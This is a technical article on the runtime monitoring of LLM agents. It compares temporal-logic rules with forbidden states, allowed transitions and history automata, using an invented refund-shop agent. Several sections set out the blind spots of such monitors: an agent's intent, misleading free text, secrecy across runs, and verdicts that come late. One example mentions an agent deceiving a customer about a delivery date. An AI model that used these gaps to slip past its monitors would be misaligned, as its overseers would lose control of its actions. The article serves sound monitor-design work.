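# Forbidden states and allowed transitions as substitutes for temporal-logic safety rules in monitoring AI agents

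## Agent runs, temporal logic and the two simpler kinds of rule

An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls a tool, receives the result, and then picks the next call. A runtime monitor is a second program that reads the record of those calls as it grows and reports or blocks any that break a written rule. Many monitors use rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually, next, or until something else happens. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal reasoning as a way to prove computer programs correct, and researchers have since applied the idea to agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language in work on verifying agents.

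Linear temporal logic (LTL) cannot express some requirements, and others need formulas that few people can read. For some, a monitor cannot determine whether the agent has complied while it is still running. A designer can then list the states the agent must never be in and the changes it may make. To work out when these two lists do the same job as the temporal rule, and what is lost when they don't, we need an example, a few terms and five operators.

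### One run, written as a trace

In this invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can read orders and private files, ask a manager for approval, issue refunds, send e-mail and change account roles. A customer complains about a broken kettle, order 1182, and the agent makes five tool calls.

| Position | Call just made | Result | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, the run starts | | none |
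| 1 | `read_order(1182)` | kettle, 80 euros, delivered | none |
| 2 | `ask_approval(1182, 80)` | request received | `asked` |
| 3 | `read_file(complaints/1182)` | the customer's letter; meanwhile the manager approves | `private`, `approved` |
| 4 | `issue_refund(1182, 80)` | paid | `refund`, `approved` |
| 5 | `send_email(customer)` | sent | `mailed`, `approved` |

A state is the set of values, at one moment, of everything the monitor records about the agent and its surroundings, which here includes the last call. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about a state, and a trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Because each state records the last call, the sets in the right-hand column are enough to write the whole trace: {}, {}, {`asked`}, {`private`, `approved`}, {`refund`, `approved`}, {`mailed`, `approved`}.

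A call with a fixed structure is easy to turn into a proposition. *MENTOR* (2026), which describes a monitor between an agent and its tools, treats a call as a pair, the tool and its arguments, so a line of code can set `refund` to true whenever the tool is `issue_refund`. The proposition `approved` needs more information, because the manager's decision is not one of the agent's calls. The monitor in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) therefore stores the inputs and outputs of each call, along with information about the state of the tools. When tasks and tool results are in ordinary prose, *MENTOR* uses a second language model to assign the labels.

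Most of the propositions in the table are true only in the state directly after a call, while `approved` stays true once approval has been received. The trace contains only what the propositions capture, so a refund of 800 euros would produce the same six sets as a refund of 80 unless the monitor also records whether the amount matches the order.

### Five operators

In the formulas below, φ and ψ stand for any formula, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then". A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and the trace satisfies a rule if the rule is true at position 0.

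| Operator | True at a position when | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| `G φ`, always | φ is true there and at every later position | `G ¬admin`: the agent's account never has the administrator role |
| `F φ`, eventually | φ is true there or at some later position | `F mailed`: the customer hears from the shop at some point |
| `X φ`, next | φ is true at the following position | `G(refund → X mailed)`: the call right after a refund is an e-mail to the customer |
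| `φ U ψ`, until | ψ is true there or later, and φ is true at every position before that | `¬refund U approved`: approval comes, and no refund comes before it |
| `φ W ψ`, weak until | `φ U ψ` is true, or φ is true from there on | `¬refund W approved`: no refund comes before approval, which may never come |

The kettle run satisfies all five rules. Only `X` and `U` are basic operators, and the others are defined from them. `F φ` abbreviates `true U φ`, `G φ` abbreviates `¬F ¬φ`, and `φ W ψ` abbreviates `(φ U ψ) ∨ G φ`.

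An "eventually" property holds if its condition is true at just one moment, even if it later becomes false. *Temporal Properties*, a page in the Learn TLA+ tutorial on the specification language that Leslie Lamport built on temporal logic, gives the example of a counter that should end at 2. A faulty version that passes through 2 on its way to 3 still satisfies "eventually the counter is 2". Similarly, the refund agent satisfies `F approved` even if the manager withdraws the approval a minute later. The stronger formula `F G approved` requires that approval eventually comes and then stays.

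Standard LTL evaluates formulas on infinite traces. This made sense for Pnueli, who had operating systems in mind and regarded halting as abnormal, but agent runs end. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) turn a run that stops into an infinite one by repeating its final state. That works badly here because the state records the last call, so a run that ends on a refund becomes a run with endless refunds.

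The other way is LTLf, which keeps the syntax of LTL but interprets it on finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, defines "always" and "eventually" to reach only as far as the last position. `X φ` is false at the last position for any φ, because there is no next position. Suppose the shop wants no two refunds in a row. On infinite traces, `G(refund → X ¬refund)` and `G(refund → ¬X refund)` mean the same thing. On a finite run that ends with a single harmless refund, the first formula is false and the second is true, so a designer who copies the first from a textbook gets a monitor that raises false alarms.

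Some combinations of temporal operators lose their usual meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, `G F φ` means that φ keeps recurring, and `F G φ` means that φ eventually becomes true and stays true. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace both mean only that φ holds at the last position. Conditional rules keep more of their meaning. For example, `G(refund → F mailed)` still means that every refund has an e-mail at some point after it. The finite reading is the natural one for agents. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks the order of tool calls, has a rule language motivated by DECLARE, an older framework of LTLf constraints. *MENTOR* counts a closing call, `done`, among the agent's actions, so a rule can specify what must have happened before the run ends.

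### Violations that show in time

LTLf defines whether a finished run satisfies a requirement, but a monitor mostly checks unfinished runs. Whether it can reach a definite verdict before a run ends depends on the kind of requirement.

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. His definitions were informal. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he made the definition of safety rigorous in 1984 and that Alpern and Schneider made the definition of liveness rigorous a year later.

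Let P be the set of traces that meet a requirement. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite opening part, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can turn into a trace in P. The rule `¬refund W approved` is a safety property. A trace that begins {}, {}, {`refund`} has already broken it, even if an approval follows at the next step. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2019) uses the same pattern for a cash machine, which may pay out money only after someone has entered a correct PIN.

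P is a liveness property if every finite opening part of a run can be continued into a run in P. `F mailed` is a liveness property because, however long the agent has gone without writing to the customer, it may still write at the next step. A monitor can therefore report a violation only once the run is over, which is why De Giacomo and Vardi call "liveness" a not fully appropriate term for "eventually" on finite traces.

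A rule's wording is a poor guide to whether it is a safety or a liveness property. `G(refund → X mailed)` sounds like an obligation, but it is a safety property because a refund followed by any other call is a bad prefix. A fixed deadline of any length, whether one call or three hundred, makes such an obligation a safety property. Katoen quotes a later remark by Lamport that liveness only approximates what people care about. In his example, they want a program to terminate within 100 years, but they prove the weaker claim that it terminates eventually, to avoid distracting assumptions about timing. Someone writing rules for a monitor has reason to use a deadline instead, because counting calls takes little computation and the monitor can detect a missed deadline during the run, which it could never do for a rule that only says "eventually".

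Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as an example, splitting it into a safety part and a liveness part. For the refund agent, `¬refund U approved` is equivalent to `(¬refund W approved) ∧ F approved`. The monitor can catch a breach of the weak until as soon as it happens, but it can only establish that approval never came once the run ends. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains every trace whose finite prefixes can each be extended to a trace in P. The liveness property contains P and every trace that violates the safety property, so only traces in P belong to both. A designer can therefore always separate out the part of a requirement that a monitor could enforce during the run, though for some requirements, such as `F mailed`, that part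 rules out nothing.

### Forbidden states and allowed changes

The simplest safety properties are state invariants, which have the form `G p`, where p contains no temporal operator, so a monitor can check each state by itself. The forbidden states are those in which p is false. `G ¬admin` is one example, but p can also be about numbers. In Lamport's opening example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another removes them, and he proves that the number n of messages in the buffer satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b in every state, where b is the buffer's capacity. The shortest bad prefix of an invariant is a series of permitted states followed by one forbidden state.

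A transition constraint is a condition on each pair of consecutive states. It has the form `G φ`, where φ may mention propositions at the present position and, under a single X, propositions at the next one. The typical pattern is `G(a → X b)`, which means that whenever a holds, b must hold in the next state. The final state of a finite run has no successor, so there is no pair left to check, and the exact counterpart in LTLf is `G(a → ¬X ¬b)`. Using plain X would also forbid the run from ending in a state where a holds.

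The most useful constraint for the refund agent puts the X on the left of the arrow. `G(X refund → approved)` requires that approval already be in place in the state just before a refund. De Giacomo and Vardi write the preconditions of actions in this form. The constraint is similar but not equivalent to `¬refund W approved`. If the agent issues the refund too early and the manager's approval arrives while the payment is going through, `refund` and `approved` first appear in the same state, which satisfies the weak until but violates the transition constraint. If the manager approves and then withdraws the approval before the agent pays, the weak until still allows the payment because it imposes no requirement after the first approval. The transition constraint forbids the payment because `approved` is false in the state just before it.

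A condition on pairs of consecutive states doesn't restrict which state comes first, so the first state sometimes needs its own rule. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the example of the German traffic light, where yellow must come before every red phase. Their formal version forbids red at position 0 and requires yellow immediately before red at any later position, which in LTL is `¬red ∧ G(X red → yellow)`.

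A list of allowed changes forbids every other change, but it cannot guarantee that the allowed ones remain available. As De Giacomo and Vardi point out, formulas of this family describe only the runs that actually happen and cannot express that an action is possible. For example, `G(X refund → approved)` holds even if a shop's refund tool is broken and no refund can be made.

### A safety property that no single state violates

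Every state invariant is a safety property, and it would be convenient if the converse held too. It does not, and Learn TLA+ has a neat example. The sentence "there is at least one server that's always online" has two readings. On the first, each state has some server online, possibly a different one each time. On the second, one particular server is online from start to finish. With two servers the formulas are

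- `G(on1 ∨ on2)`
- `G on1 ∨ G on2`

Now let the set of servers online be {1}, then {1, 2}, then {2}. Some server is online in every state, so the first formula has nothing to object to. The second is false, because server 2 was off at the start and server 1 is off at the end. After the third state no continuation can help, so these three states form a bad prefix, and the second reading is a safety property. (With infinitely many servers it would not be one. They could fail one at a time for ever, and after any finite number of steps there would still be some that had never failed.)

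Yet none of the three states is bad in itself. Even {2} would be acceptable here if server 2 had been running all along, so no list of forbidden states over these two propositions can express the second reading. A list of allowed transitions can't express it either, because the steps from {1} to {1, 2} and from {1, 2} to {2} both occur in acceptable traces. The violation is the combination of the two steps, so a monitor has to keep some information about the first state to detect it at the third.

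The monitor can put that memory into the state by keeping one extra item, the set of servers that have never been offline. In the run above, this set is {1}, then {1} again, then empty. The second reading becomes a state invariant, "the set is never empty", which the third state violates on its own. An extra item that records something about the past and does not influence the agent is called a history variable.

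A designer who replaces a temporal rule with forbidden states and allowed changes is still using LTL, because "always not p" (`G ¬p`) and "always, if a then next b" are both LTL formulas. The formula stays small because the state records the relevant history. In the table of the kettle run, `approved` is carried forward from state to state, so a condition on two neighbouring states is enough. If the monitor recorded only the moment at which the approval arrived, the formula would need a weak until or something longer. Carrying `approved` forward requires code that sets it correctly and clears it when the manager withdraws her approval.

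Lamport's 1977 paper asserts that adding variables can turn any safety property into an invariant, and he remarks in the retrospective that the rigorous definition of safety made this obvious. His later notation takes a similar approach, describing a whole system with one formula, `Init ∧ □[Next]_v ∧ L`, where □ is another way of writing G. `Init` describes the permitted first states. `Next` describes the permitted steps from one state to the next, and the brackets and subscript v also permit steps that leave the system's variables unchanged. Both are ordinary mathematics without temporal operators, and by his account `Next` can run to hundreds of lines. `L` describes what must eventually happen and takes at most a few lines of temporal logic, but it can't be replaced by a list of forbidden states or a list of allowed changes.

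## Which safety requirements fit linear temporal logic badly, and why

LTL describes the sequence of yes-or-no facts along a single trace. A requirement fits it badly when it depends on something else, such as a sum of money, the identity of an order, a clock, a second trace, or a future that didn't happen. Other requirements can be written in LTL but still cause problems, sometimes because no program can reliably determine whether one of the formula's propositions is true. The cause matters to a designer because a more expressive logic solves only some of these problems.

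### Cycles, sums, identities and clocks

Suppose the shop's audit log has to be up to date after every second call and may lag in between. Let `logged` be true whenever the log is up to date. The requirement is then that `logged` holds at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, with no condition on the odd positions. Two natural attempts at a formula forbid too much:

- `logged ∧ G(logged → X ¬logged) ∧ G(¬logged → X logged)` forces the log to alternate, so it rejects an agent whose log is always up to date.
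- `logged ∧ G(logged → X X logged)` accepts that agent, but if the log happens to be up to date at position 1, it also has to be up to date at positions 3, 5, 7 and so on.

Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, rejects the first attempt for the same reason and proves that no other formula succeeds. He considers traces in which the proposition fails exactly once, and proves that a formula with n next-operators has the same truth value on all such traces in which the failure comes after more than n steps. Two of these traces have the failure at positions n + 1 and n + 2. The trace with the failure at the odd position is acceptable and the other is a violation, but the formula has the same value on both, so it is wrong about one of them.

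The theorem follows by induction on the parts of the formula. A bare proposition depends only on position 0, where `logged` is true in all these traces. `X` moves one position closer to the failure, but the part under the `X` has one fewer next-operator, so the failure is still too far away to affect its value. `G` and `U` range over all later positions, including the failure itself, but each part of the formula has the same value at every position more than n steps before the failure, so having a few more or fewer of those positions doesn't change the result.

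Wolper's proof concerns infinite traces, but the limit also holds for finite ones. The lecture slides *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences* (Geatti and Montanari, 2023) equate the expressive power of LTL on both kinds of trace with that of counter-free automata. An automaton is a machine with a finite memory that reads a trace position by position. It is counter-free if repeating an input never takes its memory through a cycle of different settings. LTL can therefore count up to a fixed number, but it cannot express the log rule, because a machine for that rule has to cycle between "even" and "odd" as it repeatedly reads `logged`.

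This gap is easy to close, either by giving the monitor one extra bit that it flips at every step or by adding operators to the logic, as Wolper does. Each operator comes from a small grammar, such as one that generates the endlessly repeating pattern "p, anything, p, anything". Testing whether a formula in the extended logic is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL.

Requirements about sums are harder to express. One example is that the agent must never pay out more in refunds than customers have paid in since the run began. Even if every payment and refund is one euro, the monitor has to track how far payments are ahead, and that lead can grow without limit. An automaton with finite memory must be in the same state for two different leads, even though some series of refunds is acceptable after one and not after the other. So neither LTL nor Wolper's extension can express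 the rule. If refunds are instead capped at a fixed total of 1,000 euros, there are only 100,001 permitted totals in whole cents, so an LTL formula exists in principle, but it would be impractical to write or check.

Identities cause a similar problem. The rule `¬refund W approved` is satisfied when the manager approves order 1182 and the agent refunds order 1183. For three known orders the shop could write three formulas, each with its own pair of propositions, but it cannot write one for every order that may still arrive. It needs a variable:

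`G ∀o (refund(o) → O approved(o))`

Here o ranges over orders, and `O` ("once") means that something holds now or held at an earlier position. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) states the same kind of requirement in metric first-order temporal logic, which has both variables and time limits, and checks it with an existing monitor called MonPoly. The paper's simplest rules leave out the object of the approval, so any earlier approval in the run permits any later action of the risky type. It treats tying the approval to the particular object as a refinement that a memoryless check on single calls cannot express.

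LTL also can't measure elapsed time. Suppose a refund must come within 24 hours of the manager's approval, and let `signed` be true only in the state where that approval arrives. The kettle run produces the same sequence of propositions whether the manager signed a minute or a month before the refund, so no LTL formula over those propositions can separate the two cases. A metric logic adds a time window to the operator, as in `G(refund → O[0,24h] signed)`, and needs a timestamp on every state. Variables and time windows are separate additions. DejaVu, another monitor that Kekatos and Lekidis's team used, has variables but needs an extension for time windows.

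Some requirements need arithmetic over a rolling window, for example that refunds make up at most 5 percent of the orders handled in the past 24 hours. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), gives two examples from monitoring. The requirement "a drift alarm fires within k steps" fits LTL with past operators, but a bound on the false positive rate over a rolling window does not, because the logic has no addition or division. Such a bound needs a finite encoding, a first-order logic with aggregation, or a language for numerical computation on streams. A finite encoding is possible when the window is the last hundred calls, but a 24-hour window may contain any number of calls.

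### Requirements about more than one trace

A shop may want a human to be able to stop the agent at any time. As with the broken refund tool, LTL can express only what happens, here that the agent is eventually stopped (`F stopped`), and not what could happen. Computation tree logic (CTL) covers all the ways a run might continue from a given state, with A for "on every continuation" and E for "on some continuation". In CTL the requirement is `AG EF stopped`, which means that from every state the agent can reach, some continuation leads to a state in which a human has stopped it.

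Two versions of the shop's system show that LTL has no equivalent. In the first, the stop button works, so some runs end with a stop and others do not. In the second, the button is disconnected, and only the runs without a stop remain. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its runs do. Every run of the second system is also a run of the first, so the second satisfies every LTL formula that the first satisfies. Yet the requirement holds only for the first system.

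CTL can express the requirement precisely, but the monitor still lacks the evidence to check it, because both systems can produce the same trace as long as nobody presses the button. Someone has to test the button or analyse a model of the system. Otherwise, the shop has to use a substitute that the monitor can check, such as a recent signal from the stop channel.

A requirement that a breach be unlikely concerns the runs that might have happened as well as the one that did. `G ¬breach` is stricter, because a single breach violates it. A single trace is also weak evidence of how likely a breach is. An agent that commits a breach in one run out of a thousand will get through a hundred independent runs without one about nine times in ten. Probabilistic CTL, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* includes beside LTL and CTL in its definition of a safety property, can bound the probability. *ProbGuard*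 (2025), a monitor that tries to predict unsafe behaviour in vehicles and household robots, uses plain CTL to define which executions are safe and separately estimates how likely the agent's future execution is to satisfy that definition. It intervenes based on this estimate, so the quality of its warnings depends on its model of the agent.

Checking secrecy requires comparing runs. Suppose the private file holds the shop's fraud score for a customer, and the agent's e-mails must reveal nothing about it. The agent reads a high score and sends a curt two-line e-mail. We can't tell from that trace whether the score made the e-mail curt. We would also need to know what the agent would have written if the score had been low and everything else the same.

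Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced hyperproperties to describe such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can accept or reject a system's traces as a group. Secrecy requires a hyperproperty. A system with only one possible run reveals nothing about the file, whatever that run is, because its e-mails never vary. An ordinary property that accepted every system without a leak would therefore have to contain every trace, and would forbid nothing. Clarkson and Schneider also count service level agreements among the policies that ordinary properties cannot express. For example, a shop's promise of an average reply time of two minutes applies to all its runs together.

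CTL does not help with secrecy, because it too refers to only one path at a time, as Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and their co-authors (2014) point out. A formula in their logic, HyperLTL, can refer to several traces. For the fraud score, it would require any two runs whose inputs differ only in the private file to contain the same e-mails. But a language model that picks its words partly at random will break this rule without leaking anything, because it will write different e-mails even in two runs with identical files. The shop would instead have to compare how often each e-mail occurs.

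Another approach, used in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025), adds an operator for knowledge. An observer knows a fact at some point if the fact holds on every run that has looked the same to that observer so far. The shop's rule becomes `G ¬K flagged`, where `K` stands for the customer's knowledge and `flagged` for a high fraud score. This knowledge includes what people can infer. In one of the paper's examples, a rejected job applicant learns that the reason was a salary demand above some threshold, sees a similar application succeed, and can infer something about the other person's pay. The paper's prototype checks such rules on complete models of games and auctions with up to several thousand states, but a shop has no comparable model of every run its agent might produce.

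### Rules that no unfinished run can settle

"Every complaint is eventually answered" has a short, readable LTL formula, `G(complaint → F answered)`, but a monitor cannot decide it while the agent runs. The agent may still answer any complaints that are waiting, and a new complaint may arrive and never be answered, even if all the earlier ones were. Geatti and Montanari use the same form, "each a is followed by some b", as an example of a property that is neither safety nor co-safety. A co-safety property is the mirror image of a safety property, in that every trace satisfying it has a finite opening part that already guarantees the property holds.

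In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) calls a formula monitorable if every finite opening part of a trace has some finite continuation that settles whether the formula is true or false. `G ¬admin` is monitorable because the agent could acquire the administrator role at any moment, which would make the formula false. The complaint rule is not monitorable, because both outcomes remain possible after any finite continuation. Bollig's table of examples also lists `G F p` and `F G p` as non-monitorable.

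For some formulas, a monitor can reach a verdict in some runs but not in others. For example, `X asked ∨ G F mailed` requires either that the agent's first call ask for approval or that the agent keep writing to the customer forever. If the first call asks for approval, the monitor can report success immediately. If it does not, no later event can produce a verdict. Bollig uses the usual term for such an opening part of a run, an "ugly" prefix, alongside good prefixes, which guarantee compliance, and bad prefixes, which rule it out. Because this formula has an ugly prefix, it is not monitorable either.

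Monitorability does not guarantee that a monitor can detect violations during a run, or that it will reach a verdict at all. `F mailed` is monitorable because an e-mail to the customer satisfies it, but during the run a monitor can only confirm that the rule was satisfied, not that it was violated. `G ¬admin` is also monitorable, but if the agent never becomes an administrator, the monitor stays undecided to the end.

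Bollig's basic definition also depends on what the observer knows about the system. The results above assume that any trace is possible, which is reasonable for a language model. If the shop's ticket software refused new complaints while an old one was open, fewer continuations would be possible, and a designer would have to check the rule again. Under LTLf, the finite-trace version, the complaint rule gets a verdict when the run ends. That is enough for an audit, but too late to make the agent answer a complaint.

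### Formulas that exist but are hard to get right

"At most three refunds" is well within LTL's power. The formula rules out a fourth:

`¬F(refund ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F refund)))`

Each `X F` checks for another refund at a strictly later position. A monitor with a counter needs only the condition `refunds ≤ 3`. If the shop raises the limit to fifty, the formula grows to fifty-one nested refunds, while the condition changes by one number. The shorter version doesn't save the monitor any memory, because an automaton built from the nested formula also has to remember whether it has read zero, one, two, three, or more than three refunds. But the condition makes it easier for a person to confirm that the limit is three refunds, not two or four.

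Small mistakes can also change the meaning of a rule that one event must precede another. The formula `¬refund W approved` uses weak until to forbid a refund before approval. If a designer writes plain until instead, a run in which the manager refuses and the agent issues no refund counts as a violation. With an operator for the past, the rule becomes `G(refund → O approved)`, which is closer to how people say it. Geatti and Montanari note that past operators add no expressive power to LTL, so the choice between the two forms is a matter of readability.

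The formula gets longer once each refund needs a fresh approval. With `signed` marking the moment of approval, the rule on finite traces is

`(¬refund W signed) ∧ G(refund → ¬X ¬(¬refund W signed))`

The first half covers the first refund. The second half restarts the requirement after every refund, using the double negation needed for finite traces.

"Next" causes a different kind of error, because its meaning depends on when the monitor records a new state. The rule `G(refund → X mailed)` requires an e-mail directly after each refund. If the shop later has the monitor add a state whenever the bank confirms a payment, that state comes between the refund and the e-mail, and the rule fails even though the agent made the same calls in the same order. The formula for three refunds has the same weakness, since a monitor that recorded one refund state twice would count two refunds. Nested weak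 untils, `¬refund W (refund W (¬refund W …))`, avoid this double counting because repeating a state never changes the truth of a formula without `X`. However, they count unbroken stretches of refund states, so two refunds in a row would count as one.

The standard remedy for such mistakes is *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999), a catalogue that gives a ready formula for each of several recurring kinds of requirement, including absence, precedence, response and a bounded number of occurrences. Variants restrict a rule to part of a run, such as the part after some event or between two events. Designers pick a pattern and fill in the propositions, so they are much less likely to confuse "until" with "weak until". They still have to decide what counts as a step and whether an approval covers one refund or several.

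### Facts that no program can establish reliably

The rule "No e-mail misleads the customer" has one of the simplest formulas possible, `G ¬misleading`, but it is hard to determine whether `misleading` is true. A rule against card numbers in e-mails also concerns free text, but a few lines of code can check it by searching for sixteen digits in a row. No such code exists for misleading messages. In their study of tool-using agents, Kekatos and colleagues put policies about the meaning of free text outside the scope of their monitor, which can at most flag the act of sending.

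Requirements about intent fit even less well, because the monitors read messages, tool calls and tool results, and neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning. Two agents may send the same false delivery date, one because it misread the order and the other to put off a complaint, and leave identical traces. A richer logic cannot distinguish them, because variables, time windows and quantifiers over runs only combine facts the monitor already has, and the agent's reason for sending the date is not one of them.

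In the survey of fact-checking, Kekatos and colleagues warn that a solver's guarantee applies to the formula it received, "not to the sentence a human wrote". They consider a proof about a mistranslated sentence worse than no proof, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. They also discuss the objection that a logically sound statement can still mislead, because readers infer more than the words entail. "Your refund has been approved" may be true and yet mislead a customer whose money will not arrive for two months. A second language model could judge whether such messages are misleading and supply its answer as a proposition in the rule, but the rule would then be only as reliable as that model's judgement.

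The table sorts the refund agent's requirements by what stands in the way.

| Requirement | Cause of the misfit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The log is up to date after every second call | Counting in cycles | LTL cannot express it; Wolper's extension can |
| Refunds never exceed payments received | Sums without a ceiling | LTL cannot express it |
| Every refund has approval for the same order | Unlimited identities | LTL cannot express it; first-order temporal logic can |
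| A refund comes within 24 hours of approval | Clock time | LTL cannot express it; metric temporal logic can |
| Refunds are at most 5 percent of orders in the past 24 hours | Arithmetic over a window | LTL cannot express it; a metric first-order logic with aggregation can |
| A human can still stop the agent | Possible futures | LTL cannot express it; CTL can, but one trace cannot confirm it |
| A breach is unlikely | Probability | LTL cannot express it; probabilistic CTL can, given a model of the agent |
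| E-mails reveal nothing about the private file | Comparison between runs | LTL cannot express it; HyperLTL can, if the agent does not choose words at random |
| Every complaint is eventually answered | No finite opening part settles it | LTL expresses it, but no monitor can decide it during the run |
| At most three refunds | Counting by nesting | LTL expresses it clumsily |
| Each refund has a fresh approval | Precedence that starts again after each refund | LTL expresses it clumsily |
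| An e-mail directly follows each refund | "Next" depends on what counts as a step | LTL expresses it, but a change in recording can change the verdict |
| No e-mail misleads the customer | No dependable proposition | LTL expresses it, but no program can reliably supply the fact |

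## Turning requirements about the past into checks on the present state

As Lamport asserted in 1977, extra variables can turn any safety property into a state invariant. In the extreme case, one history variable holds the whole trace so far, and the invariant is "the stored trace is not a bad prefix". This invariant is equivalent to the original property, because a trace violates a safety property exactly when one of its opening parts is a bad prefix. Roşu (2012) proves in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "always P", where P is a condition on the trace so far.

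Roşu also proves that these are exactly the properties a monitor can check, where a monitor is a memory with a starting value and an update rule, and it reports a violation when the rule permits no update. Bollig uses "monitorable" in a broader sense that includes `F mailed`.

A monitor rarely needs to store the whole trace. It can store the same value for two partial traces if the rule allows exactly the same continuations after both. For example, `¬refund W approved` forbids refunds until approval. Once approval has come before any refund, the rule allows every continuation, whether the run has lasted two calls or three hundred, so the monitor only has to store the fact that approval came first.

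A history variable therefore needs a starting value and a rule that computes its new value from the old value and the new state. The agent never reads it, so deleting it from every state gives back the original trace. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1991) sets out this condition as part of a method for proving that a detailed program implements a more abstract specification. The method translates each state of the program into a state of the specification. Sometimes no translation exists until someone adds a history variable to hold a fact that the program has discarded but the specification still records. The paper also introduces prophecy variables, which record something about the future. These work in a proof about complete runs, but a monitor cannot fill them in while the agent is still running.

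### Running an automaton beside the agent

The rule that each refund needs a fresh approval took a long formula with a double negation. As an automaton it needs three states, which the monitor can store in a history variable called `mode`. The value `waiting` means that the agent has no unused approval, `ready` means that it has one, and `error` means that it has broken the rule. The variable starts at `waiting`, and the monitor updates it whenever it records a new state:

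| Old `mode` | Neither `signed` nor `refund` | Only `signed` | Only `refund` | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `waiting` | `waiting` | `ready` | `error` | `waiting` |
| `ready` | `ready` | `ready` | `waiting` | `waiting` |
| `error` | `error` | `error` | `error` | `error` |

The long formula is now equivalent to `G(mode ≠ error)`. The last column shows that an approval arriving in the same state as a refund counts for that refund and does not carry over to the next one. This decision is easy to miss in the formula.

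A person can draw the automaton for a rule this small. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) gives a general construction for LTL safety formulas.

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, the standard kind of automaton for infinite traces. It is usually nondeterministic, which means that it may have several possible next states and accepts a trace if some series of choices succeeds.
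2. Build a second automaton that keeps track of every state the first one could be in. Each state of the second automaton is a set of states of the first, so it never has to guess.
3. Mark a set as an error state if the first automaton, starting from any member of the set, can accept no continuation at all.
4. Start the second automaton together with the agent, feed it each new state of the trace, and forbid its error states.

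Checking whether the automaton is in an error state is equivalent to checking the original safety rule. If a run violates the rule, it has a bad prefix, which no continuation can make acceptable, and the automaton is in an error state at the end of that prefix. Conversely, if the automaton reaches an error state, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the agent has already broken it. The automaton enters an error state as soon as a violation is certain. It only reads the trace, so adding it doesn't change what the agent does.

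Kupferman and Vardi developed the construction for model checking, in which a program searches all the states that a model of a system can reach. Lecture slides from Brown University, *Automating safety property verification, intro to liveness*, call the same technique "stateful invariants" and apply it to an air conditioner's controller. To prove that no error state is reachable, the slides combine the controller with a model of its environment, including the button, the clock and the room temperature. A runtime monitor can use the same automaton without a model of the environment, because it checks only the run it observes.

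### How large the automaton can become

The construction can produce very large automata. Kupferman and Vardi show that for a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with n states, an automaton for the bad prefixes may need exponentially many states (2^Θ(n)). For an LTL formula, the worst case is doubly exponential in the formula's length, because translating the formula into a Büchi automaton can already cause one exponential increase.

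A monitor needs less memory than its number of automaton states suggests, because it can record which of N states it is in with about log₂ N bits. Roşu gives the example "every 2ⁿ-th event is a". With n = 10, the automaton has 1,024 states, but a monitor can implement it with a ten-bit counter. One of Kupferman and Vardi's proofs similarly relies on an automaton that records which of n letters have occurred so far. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of letters, but n bits are enough to store any of them.

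Measuring the monitor's memory in bits, rather than counting automaton states, removes one of the two exponentials. If the worst case were exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ states for a formula of length n, a formula of length 6 could require 2⁶⁴ states, too many to list, but the monitor could record its current state in 64 bits. For a formula of length 40, it would need 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes.

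Few rules that people write are nearly this bad. In the longer 2010 version of their paper, Kupferman and Vardi show that a much smaller automaton is enough for natural safety formulas if it only has to catch at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, not necessarily the shortest. Their example is the formula `G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q))`. A state without p would require q to be both true and false in the next state, so the rule is already broken when p fails. A monitor that doesn't detect the contradiction reports the violation one state later. Kupferman and Vardi consider such a delay almost harmless, which is reasonable when the aim is to find errors in a model. But if a monitor is supposed to stop a payment, the customer may already have the money by then. The designer can avoid the delay here by writing `G p`, which has the same meaning.

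A monitor can use the formula itself as the history variable, rewriting it after each state to contain only what remains to be checked, instead of building an automaton in advance. Under `¬refund W approved`, a state with neither proposition leaves the formula unchanged, an approval turns it into "true", and a refund without approval turns it into "false". Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, compared this method with automata on several sets of benchmarks, including real event logs from business processes. Rewriting handled 18 percent more of the benchmarks than automata did, because building an automaton for a large formula often ran out of time. Running both methods in parallel handled about 30 percent more than automata alone. Where both finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. Building the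 automaton once is therefore the better choice for a shop with a few short rules that apply to every run. Rewriting is more useful when the rule is a conjunction of dozens of requirements, as it often is in business processes.

### Rules written about the past

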